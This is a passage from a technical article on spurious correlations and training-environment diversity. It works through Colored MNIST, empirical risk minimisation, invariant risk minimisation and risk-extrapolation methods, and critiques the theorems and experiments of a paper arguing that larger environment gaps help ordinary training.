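# Environment diversity and spurious correlations: when larger gaps between training environments improve generalisation

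## Training environments, spurious features and the coloured-digit example

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a relation between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. A model that relies on one does well on data resembling its training set and badly on other data. The usual example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can label nearly all of its training images correctly from the colour of the ground, and then fail on a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in an Alpine pasture, but its top labels for a cow on a beach included "water"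 and "seashore" and not "cow".

Other names for much the same problem are shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) criticises the research communities behind these names for mostly citing their own work, although they share a goal.

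One possible remedy is to gather training data from several sources where the correlation differs in strength. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine cow pictures from two countries, one where 80% of the cows stand on green pasture and another where 90% do. The informal argument for this remedy is that grass is a better guide to cows in one country than in the other, whereas the animal's shape is equally good in both. The more the usefulness of grass differs between countries, the less a model gains in training by relying on it, so the model should learn not to use it. Researchers disagree about whether this plausible argument is correct, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some definitions and a worked example.

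### Environments, features and risk

An environment is a part of the training or test data that comes from one distribution, such as one hospital, camera or data source. Beery and colleagues used camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. The background hardly changes at a given location. They tested their classifiers both at the locations that supplied the training images and at new ones. In medicine the environment is often the laboratory. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines the signature that each centre's staining procedure leaves on its tissue images. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tests ten recent models on data from 34 centres, which differ in staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocol.

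Researchers usually discard the record of where each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the images so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling also hides what varied from writer to writer. Splitting a shuffled dataset in two at random does not recover the environments, because both halves follow the same distribution.

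A feature is any property of the input that a model can compute, such as the colour of the ground or the outline of an animal. The label is the correct answer attached to an example. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change or reverse elsewhere. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. The word "spurious" is slightly misleading, because the correlation between grass and cows is real in the photographs, and a model that uses it has learned something true about its training data.

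"The same relation" has two meanings in the literature. Arjovsky and colleagues require the expected label, given the value of the feature, to be equal in any two environments. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead compares the distribution of the feature, given the label, between training and test data. The two definitions can give different results when one environment contains more cows than another. In the coloured-digit example below, the two classes are about equally common in every environment, and the same features satisfy both definitions.

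Some notation makes the training objective exact. A predictor $f$ maps an input $X$ to a predicted label, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far that prediction lies from the true label $Y$. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big]$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all the training environments and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss. When the environments are the same size, this is equivalent to minimising the sum of their risks $R^e(f)$. ERM does not use the environment labels.

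Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions in an environment whose distribution differs from that of every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues pursue a stricter goal, which is to minimise the largest risk over all environments that could arise, including unobserved ones. Neither goal can be achieved without assumptions. Arjovsky (2019) stresses in the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that generalisation is futile if the test data bear no relation to the training data.

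The thesis also points out that, in the cow example, shape is a perfect predictor because every cow has the shape of a cow, while grass is right only some of the time. Given unlimited data, ERM would therefore prefer shape. A network trained on limited data may still rely on grass, because a large patch of green is easier to learn than an outline, but this results from the shortage of data and the network's tendency to learn easier features. To study how the pooled data themselves can lead ERM to a spurious feature, we need an example in which that feature is the better predictor in training.

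### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built such a case from MNIST and called it Colored MNIST; later work usually writes ColoredMNIST. The recipe has four steps.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with a probability $p_e$ that depends on the environment.
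4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The flip probability $p_e$ is the chance that colour disagrees with the label, so a low value means a strong spurious feature. It is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

The label noise in step 2 makes colour a better predictor of the training labels than shape. Even a classifier that read every digit perfectly would match the final label only 75% of the time in all three environments, because the noise rate never changes. Without the noise, shape would be a nearly perfect guide and ERM would have little to gain from colour. Colour can exceed 75% because step 3 bases it on the final label, noise included. It is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, or 85% when the two are pooled in equal parts. At test it is right 10% of the time, far worse than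 random guessing.

A classifier need not choose between the cues, of course; it could weigh both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to two bits so that one can work out the best combination by hand. One bit stands for shape and is wrong with probability 0.25. The other stands for colour and is wrong with probability $p_e$, independently of the shape bit. Out of 10,000 images, the expected counts are these:

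| Cue that matches the label | Training environments, pooled | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6,375 | 750 |
| Colour only | 2,125 | 250 |
| Shape only | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Neither | 375 | 2,250 |

A classifier has to choose between shape and colour only when they predict different labels, which happens on 3,250 training images. Colour is right on 2,125 of these, about 65%, so the rule with the fewest training errors always follows colour. Kamath and colleagues reach the same decision rule by minimising squared loss on the pooled data. Their solution is more confident when shape agrees with colour (0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1) than when it does not (0.31), but colour always determines the predicted label. In the test environment, shape and colour disagree on 7,000 of the 10,000 images, and shape is right on 6,750 of those. A classifier that follows colour gets 9,000 of the 10,000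 test images wrong.

The only sign in the training data that colour is the less reliable cue is that its accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between environments, while the accuracy of shape stays at 75%. ERM pools the environments, so it cannot use this difference. A reversal as large as the one at test time is probably rare in natural data, but the example lets an experimenter set every relevant quantity by hand, which is necessary for the arguments about diversity.

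### Number, gap and average strength

"More diverse environments" can mean at least three things. The first is the number of environments. The second is the gap, the difference between training environments in how strongly the spurious feature predicts the label. For two environments of coloured digits, Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the gap as $|p_1 - p_2|$; for more than two, the natural extension is the largest difference between any pair. The third is average strength, or how well the spurious feature predicts the label when all the training environments are pooled. In the digit example, if the environments are of equal size, average strength is one minus the mean flip probability. The table shows some combinations.

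| Flip probabilities in training | Gap | Colour right on pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 (the original) | 0.10 | 85% |
| 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.10 | 80% |
| 0.05 and 0.35 | 0.30 | 80% |
| 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.30 | 75% |
| 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.20 | 80% |

The gap between flip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35 is three times the gap between 0.15 and 0.25, but colour is right on 80% of the pooled images in both cases, and the pooled data on which ERM minimises its loss have the same distribution. Choe and colleagues held the mean flip probability at 0.2 in their main experiment and moved the two environments apart symmetrically around it. One can also keep the gap fixed and change the mean. The pair 0.35 and 0.45 has the same gap as the original pair but makes colour a weaker predictor than shape. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network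 for Invariant Learning* (2023) likewise varies the average strength of the colour correlation, raising the overall colour noise in training from 0.1 to 0.3.

Outside such designs, the gap between environments and the average strength of the colour correlation tend to change together. If the flip probability in one environment of the original pair rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3 and colour's pooled accuracy drops from 85% to 75%, level with shape. Adding a source in which the correlation is weak, the obvious way to diversify a real dataset, also widens the gap and lowers the average strength. If the model then generalises better, the improvement may come from the larger gap, the lower average strength, or both, and much of the dispute is about which.

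Because a flip probability cannot be negative, two equal-sized environments with a mean flip probability $m$ of at most one half can differ by no more than $2m$. At the original mean of 0.15, the gap cannot exceed 0.3. A gap of 0.6 requires a mean of at least 0.3, so colour predicts the label correctly on at most 70% of the pooled data and shape becomes the better predictor. If the environments differ in size, the gap can grow without making colour less predictive overall. For example, if nine tenths of the images come from an environment with flip probability 0.1 and the rest from one with 0.4, the gap is three times the original and colour is right on 87% of the pooled images, slightly more than the original 85%.

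Choe and colleagues also varied the number of environments while keeping the largest gap in flip probability at 0.2. They built training sets with three, five and ten environments, all with flip probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3. Ten hospitals with near-identical habits may well reveal less than two with different ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, formalise this idea with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. Roughly, $\gamma$ is the largest shift between environments in the average value of any spurious feature when the invariant features are held fixed. Their theory predicts that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. When $\gamma$ is zero, the invariant features may be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In the coloured-digit example, if both training environments had the same flip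 probability, colour would also meet the definition of an invariant feature across the training data, and, as Choe and colleagues note, no algorithm could tell it from shape by invariance alone.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about the gap. Some hold that a wide gap makes ordinary training enough. *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (2022) comes close to this view, arguing that diverse data lower the training accuracy of a spurious correlation and so make a learner more likely to exclude it. Arjovsky and colleagues, and later Choe and colleagues, treat the gap as useful only to methods that compare environments, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. Sceptics, who draw on Kamath and colleagues among others, hold that a wide gap often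 doesn't help, because even a method built to exploit it can still use the spurious feature.

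## The view that larger gaps make ordinary training enough

A wider gap between environments can affect what ERM learns only by changing the pooled data. The case for relying on ordinary training is that a wider gap usually changes the data in a way that makes ERM rely less on spurious features. If colour predicts the label well in one environment and badly in another, a classifier that follows colour makes many errors in the second, and these errors raise its average loss. Once they outnumber the errors of a classifier that follows shape, minimising the average loss favours shape. If this is right, nobody has to record which environment each example came from or tune a penalty term.

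### The arithmetic of pooling

In the original data, the error rate across the pooled images is 15% when predicting from colour and 25% when predicting from shape. If the flip probability in the second environment rises from 0.2 to 0.5, colour is no better than chance there. Its error rate is then 10% on one half of the data and 50% on the other, or 30% overall. The error rate for shape is still 25%, so shape becomes the better single cue.

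A network can use both cues, so we also need to know how it weighs them. Suppose that it minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which grows as the predicted probability of the true label falls. Because the two cues err independently, the best predictor on the pooled data simply adds up the evidence. A cue with pooled error rate $p$ contributes a log-odds weight of

$$w(p) = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

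towards the label it indicates. Shape has a weight of 1.10 throughout. Colour has a weight of 1.73 with the original pair and 0.85 with the pair 0.1 and 0.5. When the cues disagree, the heavier one determines the predicted label, which means colour in the original data and shape in the new data.

The two weights are equal when colour's average flip probability is 0.25, as with the pair 0.1 and 0.4. In the reversed test environment, the best pooled predictor scores 10% if the average is below 0.25 and 75% if it is above.

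The training loss changes more smoothly. In the original data, adding colour to a predictor that already uses shape lowers the pooled cross-entropy from 0.56 to 0.35. With the pair 0.1 and 0.5, adding colour lowers it only to 0.50, so the gain is less than a third as large.

ERM still gives colour some weight. With weights of 1.10 for shape and 0.85 for colour, the best predictor gives the label indicated by shape a probability of 88% when colour agrees and 56% when it disagrees. If a badly drawn digit makes the shape hard to classify, colour can still determine the prediction. Colour's weight reaches zero only when the average flip probability is 0.5, for instance with environments at 0.1 and 0.9. The training data then already contain the reversal that made the test environment hard.

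This calculation describes the best possible predictor, but gradient descent may not find it. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyse how a two-layer convolutional network learns one invariant and one spurious feature under ERM. They prove that a simplified network with linear activations learns both features, given enough data. If the spurious feature has the lower average error rate, its coefficient grows faster at every training step. This condition gives the same crossing point as the calculation above.

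They also trained networks on both sides of it. On the original coloured digits, ERM reached 17% accuracy in the test environment. It reached 73% in a second version, where they cut the label noise to 10% and set the colour flip probabilities to 0.2 and 0.25, which makes shape the better predictor. The gap between those probabilities was only 0.05, half the original, so ERM can do well without a wide gap.

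### A noisy copy of the answer

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, make the fullest case that the gap itself helps ordinary training. They want to explain why carefully implemented ERM sometimes outperforms methods designed for unfamiliar environments, and they attribute it to large differences between the training environments. They begin with a regression problem:

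$$y = \gamma z_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = y + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $z_1$ is a cause of the target $y$, and $z_2$ is a noisy copy of $y$. The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have variances $b$ and $c$. The task is to predict $y$ from $z_1$ and $z_2$. An invariant predictor gives $z_1$ a weight of $\gamma$ and ignores $z_2$, since the quality of the copy can change between environments. Least squares, the regression form of ERM, instead gives these weights:

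$$w_1 = \gamma\,\frac{c}{b+c}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If both variances are 1, ERM gives the copy a weight of 0.5. If $c$ rises to 9, the weight falls to 0.1. ERM therefore gets closer to the invariant predictor as the copy gets noisier.

When there are several environments, Zheng and Teng average these fractions over them. They argue that $b$ must stay constant for the causal relation to be invariant, that $c$ must therefore grow from one environment to the next, and that this growth is a distribution shift. The averaging is slightly wrong, because minimising the pooled squared error gives a ratio of averages, $w_2 = \bar b/(\bar b + \bar c)$, where the bars denote means over the environments.

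The argument also has a larger problem, because the corrected formula contains no term for the difference between environments. ERM learns the same weights from thirty environments with equally noisy copies as from thirty very different ones with the same average noise. The benefit in this example comes from a large $c$, and $c$ can be large in every environment with no shift between them.

Zheng and Teng's regression experiments fit this reading. They built one dataset with three training environments, numbered 1 to 3, and another with thirty, numbered 1 to 30, with 10,000 samples in each environment. The environment's number sets the spread of $z_1$ and of the noise in the copy, while $b$ stays at 1. They describe the number as a variance, but the errors they report match a standard deviation. If it is a standard deviation, the average noise variance of the copy is 4.7 in the small dataset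 and 315 in the large one, so ERM should give the copy a weight of 0.18 in the small dataset and 0.003 in the large one. They report ERM weights of around 0.2 on the small dataset, and their plot shows that the weights learned from the large dataset are closer to the true values.

The prediction errors are a further check. The target in these data is a sum over 20 copies of the example, so an invariant predictor would have a mean squared error of about 20 in every environment. ERM's error was 14.7 in the first training environment, 19.4 in the third and 23.3 in an unseen fourth, close to the 14.2, 19.2 and 23.5 given by the ratio-of-averages formula. IRM put less weight on the copy but had larger errors, from 23.3 to 29.4, even though Zheng and Teng show only the run with the lowest out-of-distribution risk for each method. So on the small dataset ERM relies slightly on the copy and does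 slightly worse as a result. On the large one it ignores the copy because the copy has become almost useless, and a single environment with the same average noise would have had the same effect.

Zheng and Teng also state that, even without a gap between environments, the ERM solution is an invariant predictor if the causal relation between inputs and target is linear and the same in every environment. In the proof, they replace the probability of the target given its causes with its probability given all the inputs. The two are equal only if the inputs include no effects of the target. In their own example, $z_2$ is such an effect, and ERM gives it a positive weight. The proposition holds for data without effects of the target among the inputs, but such data do not have the problem found in the coloured digits.

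### The error bounds

The paper's main theoretical support is a pair of theorems about $E$ environments, each with its own labelling function $s_i$, the rule that assigns labels there. The theorems measure the shift between two environments by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. In the first theorem no pair has a divergence above $\alpha$. Take any predictor, and let $F$ be the share of environments in which it lies at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from the labelling function. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

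$$F \le 1 - \frac{\alpha + \log 2}{\log(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}$$

as long as $\alpha$ is at most $\log\frac{E-1}{2}$. The bound falls as $\alpha$ rises, and Zheng and Teng conclude that a larger shift means fewer failures. Their second theorem has the same form but allows noisy binary labels.

The proof rests on Fano's inequality, a result from information theory about guessing which of $M$ equally likely hypotheses produced some data. In the standard form given by Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, the probability of a wrong guess is *at least*

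$$1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log M}$$

where $I$ measures how much the guess reveals about the true hypothesis. Statisticians use the inequality to show that a task is impossible, because it sets a floor under the error of every method. Lowering the floor makes success possible but doesn't bring it about.

Zheng and Teng first show that the expected share of failures is at least $1-\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the first fraction in their bound. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the observed share is unlikely to be far above the expected share. To get their theorem this way, they would need the expected share to be at *most* $1-\sigma$, but their lower bound allows it to be higher.

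The proof also has a smaller problem. Fano's inequality counts every guess that is not exactly right as an error, whereas the theorem allows a distance below $\varepsilon$. Zheng and Teng do not adjust the lower bound for this tolerance, although Duchi and Wainwright (2013) show in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* that it has to change, because several hypotheses may lie within the tolerance.

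A numerical example shows that the theorem itself is false, not just a step in its proof. With 1,001 environments, $\alpha = 6$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 7%. The theorem covers *any* predictor, so even one that mislabels every input would have to be close to the correct labelling function in 93% of the environments. The example doesn't need a large shift, because the theorem uses $\alpha$ only as an upper limit, and 1,001 almost identical environments also stay below 6.

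The separate labelling functions are also a problem. If they differ from one another by more than $2\varepsilon$, a single predictor can lie within $\varepsilon$ of at most one of them, so it fails in at least 1,000 of the 1,001 environments. In the first theorem the labels contain no noise, so the KL divergence can be finite only if the labelling functions agree on the inputs that occur. The environments must therefore share one rule, whatever the shift. The second theorem allows different rules, but the lemma behind its proof keeps the distribution of inputs fixed, so all of the shift comes from differences in the correct labels for the same inputs. An invariant predictor needs this relation between inputs and labels to stay the same.

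The bounds therefore do not support the claim that a large gap improves ERM. Fano's inequality supports only the weaker claim that no method can reliably tell apart environments whose data are nearly identical. Zheng and Teng present their experiments as a test of the general argument, not of the theorems. With two training environments, as in their digit data, the bound is undefined because $\log(E-1)$ is zero.

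### Coloured digits with a wider gap

Zheng and Teng's experiments are better evidence. They compared the original flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 with a pair of 0.1 and 0.5, and kept the reversed environment at 0.9. ERM's accuracy rose from 28.3% to 49.5% in the reversed environment and fell from 83.6% to 76.3% in the environment at 0.1, where colour is most useful. They regard the fall as more informative, since a model that ignored colour and read every digit correctly would score 75% everywhere. Together, the two changes suggest that the network relied less on colour, but 49.5% is about what random guessing would achieve on a task with two classes.

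They then changed the second environment's value in ten steps and kept the first at 0.1. The text says the second environment ended at 0.55, but the figure plots the gap between the two environments, so the second ran from 0.2 to 0.65. The table shows some of the results beside the pooled calculations.

| Flip probability in second environment | Colour errs on pooled data | Colour's ideal weight (shape: 1.10) | Best pooled predictor, reversed environment | ERM, reversed environment | ERM, environment at 0.1 |
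|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15% | 1.73 | 10% | 28% | 84% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 1.39 | 10% | 39% | 81% |
| 0.40 | 25% | 1.10 | tie | 41% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 0.85 | 75% | 49% | 76% |
| 0.60 | 35% | 0.62 | 75% | 54% | 75% |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.51 | 75% | 56% | 73% |

Measured accuracy rises as predicted, but without the predicted jump. One likely reason is the small dataset. Zheng and Teng used only a tenth of MNIST (5,996 training images), and a network trained on grey versions reached about 65%, compared with 73% for the grey model of Arjovsky and colleagues. If these networks misclassify about 35% of new images by shape, colour remains the better cue until the second environment reaches 0.6. Some digits are also easier to read than others, so shape probably becomes the better cue at different points for different images. The pooled arithmetic also ignores that networks can memorise exceptions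 in the training data.

Zheng and Teng fitted a straight line to the ten results. Accuracy in the reversed environment rose by about six percentage points for each increase of 0.1 in the second flip probability, and accuracy in the environment at 0.1 fell by about two. Both trends are clear. Zheng and Teng also compare the coefficients for the two environments and infer that the second has the greater influence. This is less convincing, because the first environment's flip probability never varied, so its coefficient only stands in for the intercept. Widening the gap also lowered the average strength of the colour correlation. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) avoid this confound in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* by varying the gap around a fixed average.

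Zheng and Teng tested more directly how much the networks still used colour by swapping red and green in the test digits. In the environment at 0.1, the swap reduced ERM's accuracy from 83.6% to 28.9% after training with the narrow gap, and from 76.3% to 43.6% after training with the wide one.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often colour determined the model's prediction. At a flip probability of 0.1, swapping the colours turns 90% of the images from matches into mismatches and 10% from mismatches into matches, a net change of 80%. Dividing the loss of accuracy by 0.8 suggests that colour determined the prediction for roughly 68% of the images with the narrow gap and 41% with the wide one. The same calculation for the reversed environment gives 71% and 34%. Reliance on colour was much lower with the wider gap, but still considerable.

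A network that ignores colour makes the same predictions before and after the swap, so its accuracy cannot change, however noisy the labels are. Zheng and Teng are therefore too generous in tolerating changes of up to 25 points on the ground that a quarter of the labels are noisy. Even by that standard, ERM with the wide gap fails in two of the three environments. It passes in the one at 0.5, where the swap changed its accuracy by only 3.7 points, but colour is unrelated to the label there, so a network that used only colour would also pass.

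The comparison covered several other methods. ERM++ is an improved recipe for ordinary training. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments, and RDM tries to match the distributions of the losses. Fish aligns the gradients from different environments, EQRM minimises a high quantile of the loss across environments, and P-IRM asks for only partial invariance. These are the accuracies in the reversed environment:

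| Method | Training at 0.1 and 0.2 | Training at 0.1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| ERM++ | 27.3% | 49.3% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Fish | 26.3% | 47.9% |
| EQRM | 27.8% | 48.3% |
| RDM | 33.1% | 54.6% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| P-IRM | 18.4% | 58.5% |
| IRM, fixed classifier scale | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| P-IRM, fixed classifier scale | 32.2% | 44.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

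Every method with access to colour did better with the wider gap. ERM and five other methods gained between 20 and 22 points, while IRM gained 42 and P-IRM 40. With the wide gap, swapping the colours changed IRM's accuracy by about 10 points in the environments at 0.1 and 0.9, while ERM's changed by 33 and 27 points. If the wider gap helped only by making colour a worse predictor on the pooled data, it is hard to see why IRM would gain about twice as much as ERM.

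The ranking is somewhat uncertain, however. Each test environment contained only 332 images, so differences of two or three points mean little. Zheng and Teng also took the settings for every method from a public code library without tuning them. That may be why IRM scored 15.2% with the narrow gap, while Arjovsky and colleagues had reached 66.9% with the same flip probabilities.

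## The view that the gap is a signal for methods that compare environments

ERM pools the coloured digits from all training environments, so it cannot use the change in colour's accuracy between them. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that such changes distinguish unstable features from stable ones, and that a method must keep the environments separate to use them. On this view, a wider gap makes unstable features easier to detect, even if colour's accuracy on the pooled data stays the same. That would also explain why IRM gained about twice as much as ERM in Zheng and Teng's comparison.

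### Testing sets of features

The idea is older than IRM. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the relation between a target and its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes a list of candidate features and tests every subset $S$ of it. The hypothesis for a subset is that a single regression holds in all environments:

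$$Y^e = X_S^e\,\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ must be the same in every environment $e$, and the noise must be independent of the features in $S$. The method discards the subsets that fail these conditions and reports only the features common to all the remaining subsets.

Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The first fits a regression on all environments but one and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments, so it also needs the environment labels.

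Zheng and Teng's noisy-copy regression illustrates the test. Suppose the cause $z_1$ has a coefficient of 1, and $z_1$ and the noise in $y$ each have variance 1. The noise in the copy $z_2$ has variance 1 in the first environment and 9 in the second.

| Features in the regression | First environment | Second environment | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of $y$: 2 | variance of $y$: 2 | yes |
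| $z_1$ | coefficient 1 | coefficient 1 | yes |
| $z_2$ | coefficient 0.67 | coefficient 0.18 | no |
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | coefficients 0.5, 0.5 | coefficients 0.9, 0.1 | no |

The test rejects both subsets that contain the copy. It cannot yet identify $z_1$ as a cause, because the empty subset also passes, so no feature is common to every accepted subset. If the spread of $z_1$ also changes, so does the variance of $y$. The test then rejects the empty subset, and the method reports $z_1$. Peters and colleagues write that interventions on the effects of a target only rule those effects out as causes.

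A larger difference between environments lets the test reject more subsets. If the copy's noise variance had risen from 1 to only 1.1, its coefficient in the last row would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.476, and detecting such a small change would take several hundred times as much data. If the environments are identical, the empty subset always passes and the method identifies no causes. Merging environments gives each test more data but removes the differences between the merged parts. Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between statistical power and identifiability.

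If the assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, invariant causal prediction selects a false cause at most 5% of the time, however similar the environments are. In simulations covering 100 settings, it stayed within that limit, while every competing method had error rates of 40% or more in some settings. It recovered the exact set of causes more often than any other method in 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise did so in 54. Ordinary regression on the pooled data did worse than invariant causal prediction in all 100 settings, so comparing environments helped here. However, invariant causal prediction keeps its error rate low by often leaving out true causes.

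Invariant causal prediction is hard to apply to images. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added feature, and individual pixels are not candidate causes, so someone would first have to supply variables such as "colour" and "shape".

### From a test to a training objective

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a search over representations. A representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total risk, on the condition that $w$ is the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately:

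$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

A representation that encodes only the digit's shape meets the condition, because the best classifier using shape is the same in both environments. A representation that includes colour fails the condition, because the best classifier relies on colour more when it gives the wrong label 10% of the time than when it does so 20% of the time.

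Solving this exactly would mean retraining the classifier to its optimum in every environment each time the representation changed. Arjovsky and colleagues arrived at a practical version in three steps. They first turned the condition into a penalty. The obvious choice, the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, behaves badly: as the representation shrinks an unstable feature towards zero, the best classifier scales it back up without limit, so the penalty jumps at exactly the solution one wants. They therefore measured how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define an optimum. Finally, because any rescaling of the classifier can be absorbed into the representation, they fixed $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

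$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures whether multiplying all of the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment $e$. It is zero when the model is, on average, neither overconfident nor underconfident there. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the objective penalises a nonzero gradient. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is ERM, and a very large $\lambda$ makes the penalty outweigh accuracy.

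### The two-environment regression

Their first example is a regression where one can check the outcome by hand:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. $X_2$ is again a noisy copy of the target, and least squares on both features gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, 0.95 in the second and 0.94 when equal amounts of data from each are pooled. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient, 1, in both environments.

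The IRMv1 penalty recovers this regression exactly. Write the predictor as $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$ and let $u = v_1 + v_2$. The gradient in an environment is zero when

$$\sigma^2\big[u(u-1) + v_2(v_2-1)\big] + v_2^2 = 0$$

With a single environment, the equation has a curve of solutions. For it to hold at two different values of $\sigma^2$, the bracket and $v_2$ must both be zero. This leaves only two predictors, $X_1$ with a coefficient of 1 and the predictor that always outputs zero. The second has twice the error of the first, so minimising the risk excludes it.

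This argument holds for any difference between the two variances, but the size of the difference matters when $\lambda$ is finite. The invariant predictor has a mean squared error of 15 across the two environments, against 0.94 for the pooled one, and its IRMv1 objective is lower only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. Changing the variances to 5 and 25 keeps their mean and both errors the same but quadruples the pooled predictor's penalty, so $\lambda$ only has to exceed about 10.

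Arjovsky and colleagues claim that IRM can extrapolate. They say that robust learning from these two environments works for noise levels between those in the training data, whereas the IRM solution works at any level. The claim is right for this example, since the rule $Y \approx X_1$ remains the best use of $X_1$ whatever $\sigma^2$ is and however $X_2$ changes. But if $X_2$ does not change, the rule is much less accurate than the pooled predictor. At $\sigma^2 = 10$ the rule's error is 10, and the pooled predictor's error is larger only once the noise in $X_2$ has grown from 1 to more than 11.

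The general theorem behind the claim covers linear models and requires more environments than the example has. With $d$ observed features and a representation of rank $r$, it requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways, which is more than three when $d = 2$ and $r = 1$. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough in practice. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves, without assuming linearity, that solving the ideal IRM problem minimises the worst risk over all environments. Among other conditions, the proof assumes that every representation invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all the others, which is most of what one would want to establish.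 Toyota and Fukumizu leave open how to recognise training environments that satisfy this condition, and their proof does not cover IRMv1.

### Comparing losses between environments

A simpler signal is the loss itself. A model that relies on colour does better where colour is reliable, so its losses differ between environments, while a model that reads only shape has the same loss in both. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, penalise the variance of the losses:

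$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big)$$

This is V-REx, which is the same as ERM when $\beta = 0$. As $\beta$ grows, making the losses equal comes to matter more than making them small, so V-REx can raise the loss in the easier environment to match the loss in the harder one. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) change the penalty slightly and derive a theory-based way to choose its weight, which they say V-REx lacked.

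Group DRO also computes a separate loss for each environment but minimises only the largest, $\max_e R^e(f)$. Any mixture of the environments has a loss between the smallest and the largest of theirs, so Group DRO also protects against the worst mixture. Krueger and colleagues call this interpolation. In a second method, MM-REx, they extend it by letting the weights in the mixture fall to some negative number $-k$:

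$$\max_{q}\ \sum_e q_e R^e(f) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_e q_e = 1,\quad q_e \ge -k$$

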